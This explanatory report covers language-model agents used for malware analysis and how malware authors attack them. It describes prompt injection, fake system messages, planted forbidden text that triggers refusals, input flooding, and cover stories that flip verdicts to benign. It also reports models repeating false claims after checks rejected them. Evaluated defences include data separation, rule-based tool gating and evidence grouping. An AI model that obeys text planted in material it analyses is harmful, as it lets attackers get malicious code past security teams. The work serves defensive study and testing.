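A language model reads text, so it can work directly on code, error messages and analysis reports that a classifier would first have to turn into numbers. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, read their output and choose the next step. Given a suspicious program, the agent does much of what a human analyst does and gives a verdict with written reasons. However, much of what the agent reads comes from the program's author.

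### How an agent reaches a verdict

In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype agent that reverse-engineers a program with no information about where it came from. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the process:

1. Conventional tools identify the file's type and structure and pick out areas of interest.
2. Two analysis frameworks, angr and Ghidra, reconstruct the control-flow graph, a map of the order in which parts of the program can run.
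3. The language model works through the key functions and summarises what each one does. It can call decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code, as well as sandboxes and other tools.
4. Each result goes into a log called the chain of evidence.
5. A validator tool can check the claims in the report against that log, drawing on statements from Microsoft's malware experts.
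6. The system writes a final report and labels the file malicious or benign.

In one test, the agent examined a program that shuts down antivirus software. It found the code responsible but also mistook another function for a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and the verdict was still correct.

A language-model agent reads a program's code and decides where to look next. IBM's "cognitive" system of the 2010s also processed language, but mainly reports and news about malware, while other software measured the files. An agent also gives reasons that an analyst can check, whereas a product like DeepArmor returned a confidence score.

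The agent still depends on the older tools for everything it reads. The survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) found that agents do their static analysis on decompiled code. Systems that analyse Android apps run a decompiler first because many language models can't process app packages directly. Packing can therefore hide a program from an agent much as it does from a static classifier. A sandbox log still covers only one run of the program.

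### Measured performance

Microsoft tested Project Ire on Windows drivers and on nearly 4,000 files that were waiting for manual review.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Benign files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The malicious drivers came from a public database and the benign ones from Windows Update, so the language models may have been trained on some of them. The second test is more informative because all of its files were newer than the models' training data and no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify them.

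The three published rates imply that about 55% of the files in the second test were malware. The agent flagged roughly 650 files, about 580 of them correctly. About half of the roughly 3,350 files it did not flag were malicious, so its "benign" verdict gave almost no information about whether a file was safe. If experts accepted every "malicious" verdict and checked the rest, they would still need to examine about five files in six.

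Even if the agent performed as well as it did on drivers, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 files, while finding 83 of the 100 malicious ones. That is too many false alarms for the start of a detection pipeline, so the agent fits better at the end, after levels that need less computation have classified the ordinary files. Microsoft planned to use it inside Defender to analyse program files. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security of several cases in which the agent contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right, but such anecdotes don't show how often experts should defer to it.

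*MARS* (Choi, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement in which the language model does not choose any tools. Software collects static evidence about a file, and the model classifies the file in a single call. The test set had 597 Windows files and 598 Linux files, and about half of each group was malicious. The table gives the share of files that each model labelled suspicious or malicious.

| Model | Windows malware | Windows benign | Linux malware | Linux benign |
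|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 18.5% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.3% | 10.4% | 59.4% | 0.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.7% | 1.0% | 92.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0% | 2.4% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 76.7% | 1.7% | 85.9% | 0.7% |

A small set of decision trees did about as well as the language models using only five facts about each file: processor type, size, randomness of the bytes, packing and digital signature. The trees' balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of benign files labelled correctly) was 93.6% on Windows and 88.8% on Linux, compared with 92.4% and 90.9% for the average language model. The test set made this easy because malware made up 88% of the 32-bit Windows files but only 14% of the 64-bit ones. The trees had also trained on this collection, unlike the language models.

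The models seem to use more than these five facts. On the 300 files where the trees' predictions were least certain, the trees were right 71% of the time and the models 84% to 94%. Choi cautions that this doesn't prove the models reasoned about behaviour, since product names and other text in a file could also have revealed the answer.

The verdicts also vary from run to run. Choi ran three of the models ten times on each of 59 files. Depending on the model and the file format, the label stayed the same in all ten runs for 63% to 93% of the files. Whether a file was flagged at all was more consistent, staying the same for 70% to 100% of the files. When a file's verdict varies, an attacker might get a better one just by resubmitting it.

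### Turning reasons into a score

A written explanation need not show what determined the verdict. Choi cites earlier research in which language models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their answers. MARS therefore also has a second mode, in which the model only lists claims about the program and a fixed formula computes the verdict. Each claim has a category, which carries a weight, and a severity from 1 to 5, which carries a multiplier. The score is

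*S* = Σ *w*(category) × *m*(severity), summed over all claims.

A claim of suspicious API use at severity 4 adds 2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75 to the score, and a network indicator at severity 3 adds 1 × 1 = 1. The total of 3.75 exceeds GLM-5.2's threshold of 3.025, so the file counts as suspicious. If the model also reports a sign of harmlessness at severity 3, such as a known publisher, the score drops by 1.5 to 2.25 and the file counts as benign.

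This is a linear classifier that uses features extracted by a language model. Added content can lower its score, a weakness that monotone detectors avoid. It was also 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate, depending on the model, than asking the model directly for a verdict. But an operator can see how much each claim contributed to the score and change the weights without calling the model again.

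### Malware that addresses its analyst

A program's author controls its text strings, function names and metadata, and, in a script, the comments. The model receives this text in the same input as the analyst's instructions and cannot reliably distinguish the two. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions to the model in the program it is analysing, a technique called prompt injection.

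The prototype that Check Point Research documented in 2025 took the most direct approach and asked for a clean verdict, but this failed against OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Later samples more often try to stop the analysis than to get a clean verdict. For example, macOS.Gaslight contains false system messages formatted like the prompts an analysis pipeline might use. According to SentinelLABS, these messages report problems such as expired sessions and a lack of memory, so that an agent might conclude its own session was failing.

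Other samples contain text meant to make the model refuse to analyse them. Many language models decline requests about subjects such as weapons, and a separate safety filter may cut off an answer that touches on them. ESET found a decoy request of this kind in the comments of a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker but did not report whether it worked.

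The same idea appeared in attacks on public code libraries. Zscaler dates the first prompt injection in the Hades campaign, which spread malicious Python packages, to 8 June 2026. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quotes an analysis of a payload that opened with a comment containing text on forbidden subjects and false instructions. The computer skips comments when it runs the code. StepSecurity found text in Hades packages that instructed any model reading a package to report it as clean.

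Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested whether text planted in malware could make a model refuse to analyse it. The test file came from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages for JavaScript. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every mode Cohen tried, and Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the models had begun to describe the malicious code before the filters removed their partial answers. Cohen tested only one file, and vendors can change their filters at any time, but the result shows that the technique can work against widely used models.

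An attacker can also supply more text than the model can process. ESET describes an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's limited input before the model reached the malicious code. Choi's results suggest this could work against a poorly designed pipeline. Eleven malicious files failed with all six models because the evidence collected from them was too large, between 2.9 and 25.2 megabytes. The collector limited the number of strings but not their length.

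### How misleading content changes verdicts

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler attack that gives the model no instructions. They added text to malicious Windows files that presented each file as part of a legitimate security product. The added text never runs and leaves the suspicious functions visible, but it provides an innocent explanation for them. Before the text was added, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 35 of 50 malicious files.

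| Model | Called benign after the change | Called anything other than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

Direct instructions to call the file benign changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts to benign, while a basic version of the security-product story changed 29. Resistance to crude prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a plausible story. The story also has to fit the program. A vague claim of harmless purpose changed 14 verdicts, and the security-product story was less convincing on 40 malicious Linux files, many of which resembled software for hijacking household devices. Gemini called 16 of those files benign, and the other two models rarely changed their verdicts on them.

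The last column of the table probably overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts. Their analysis of confidence scores includes nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro rated suspicious both before and after the change. They also tested each model only once on each file. They left the executable parts of the files untouched but did not run the altered programs to confirm their behaviour.

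The MARS study compared several kinds of change on 182 files and three models. Hiding the indicators that analysts usually look for, as obfuscated malware does, reduced detection by 10 percentage points when the model gave the verdict directly and by 29 points when the formula gave it. Detection by a set of fixed rules fell from 34% to zero. Adding benign-looking material reduced detection by 4.4 points for direct verdicts and had no clear effect on the formula's verdicts. Adding large amounts of irrelevant material did not clearly reduce detection, but the share of benign files that the models called benign fell by 5.5 to 11 points.

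Planted instructions had no clear effect on average, but one model failed badly. With the formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged before, compared with 5 of 75 for Gemma4-31B and none of 64 for GLM-5.2. Choi edited the collected evidence, not the programs, and did not tailor the edits to the models, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

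The most obvious defence is to mark everything from the file as data and tell the model not to obey it. MARS already did this in the tests above. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured the effect of separating the file's text from the rest of the input, using 20 harmless programs and two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Text planted to make the model propose an unsafe action succeeded in 35 of 40 cases when it was mixed into the rest of the input, and in 15 of 40 when the system presented it only as data. Neither model proposed the action on unaltered programs.

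Separation is less effective against a cover story, because it contains no instruction for the model to ignore. Choi and colleagues told Gemini to treat all text in a file as controlled by the attacker and to verify any claim it made. Gemini still called 15 of the 35 malicious files benign, down from 29.

Filters that look for suspicious text are also unreliable. Santos-Grueiro cites tests by Crawford and colleagues in which a filter caught all 20 attacks placed in a list of a program's strings. In decompiled code, the filter caught only 15 of 24 altered functions. Attacks adapted to a second, learned filter evaded it in 13 of 20 cases.

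A firmer safeguard is to have ordinary software, not the model, decide which tool requests may run. In Santos-Grueiro's test, fixed rules blocked all 15 of the remaining unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst. The planted text could still mislead the model, but the model could not act on it. The rules do not improve the quality of the analysis, and only 8 of the 40 legitimate requests led to a successful result.

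### Checking claims against evidence

Tool restrictions don't prevent a wrong verdict, so the system also has to check the model's claims. For example, a program may contain a string that mentions stealing passwords but no code that does so. If three tools each report the string, a system that counts reports would treat one piece of text as three pieces of evidence. Santos-Grueiro found that a check that counted reports accepted 23 of 40 false claims. When the system grouped reports by the place in the program they came from, it accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 40 claims that had proper support.

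The problem was worse with real output from three analysis tools. The check accepted all 32 false claims when it counted reports separately, but none when it grouped them. Grouping doesn't correct every mistake, since 6 of 32 false claims about unaltered programs passed with or without it. It also needs a reliable record of where each report came from. The model's free-text answer repeated the false claim in all 32 cases, even after the check had rejected it, so Santos-Grueiro had ordinary software write the final report from the approved claims alone.

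To counter cover stories, Choi and colleagues propose checking claims of identity against facts that are hard to forge, such as a valid digital signature from the named company. This should stop many false stories, but they did not test it. It would also not show whether unsigned software is legitimate.

An agent that runs a program can also compare the text the program contains with its observed behaviour. The only measurement in the MARS study covers 20 hand-picked files. Adding a record of the program's behaviour raised the number of Windows malware samples flagged from 5 to 7 out of 7, but lowered the number of Linux samples flagged from 6 to 5 out of 7. The sample is far too small to show whether adding this record helps in general.

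### Second models and human review

ESET recommends that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe. The ALIBI results support this, because GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 altered files benign. A rule that passes a file only if all three models call it benign would have stopped all 30 files that fooled Gemini. But the experiment included no benign files, so the rule's false-alarm rate is unknown. It could be high if one of the models resembles Gemini 2.5 Flash, which flagged 18.5% of benign Windows files in the MARS test.

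A second call to the same model is a weaker check because both calls may make the same mistake. MARS has an optional second pass that marks each claim as supported, uncertain or unsupported, but the tested version ignored those marks when it computed the verdict, so their value is unmeasured. Using more agents can also make an attack more likely to succeed. Santos-Grueiro cites a study of indirect prompt injection with GPT-4o by Chang and colleagues, in which attacks that tried to run code succeeded 2–4% of the time against single agents and 72–80% of the time against a team of agents. Chang and colleagues attribute the increase partly to agents passing on tasks with incomplete context.

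People remain the last check, which works only if the right files reach them. Cohen warns that a pipeline may record a refusal as "nothing found". That would repeat the fault in SLIFER, which labelled a file benign if its tools could not analyse it. Cohen advises sending refused files to static analysis, a sandbox or a person, and treating text written to manipulate an analyser as evidence against the file. In the Shai-Hulud case, simpler signs would have been enough to flag the malware, such as a script that ran on installation in a package that supposedly contained only type definitions. If every refusal went to a person, attackers could provoke refusals to fill the queue, and ESET expects some to exploit the resulting delays.

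An attack can also lower a file's priority for review without changing its label. On ten files that GPT-5.5 Pro still called malicious in the ALIBI test, its stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysts who review the most certain or most severe cases first would reach such files later. A log like Project Ire's chain of evidence then lets them check the reasoning step by step. However, Microsoft has published results only for the agent working alone, not for analysts working with its reports.
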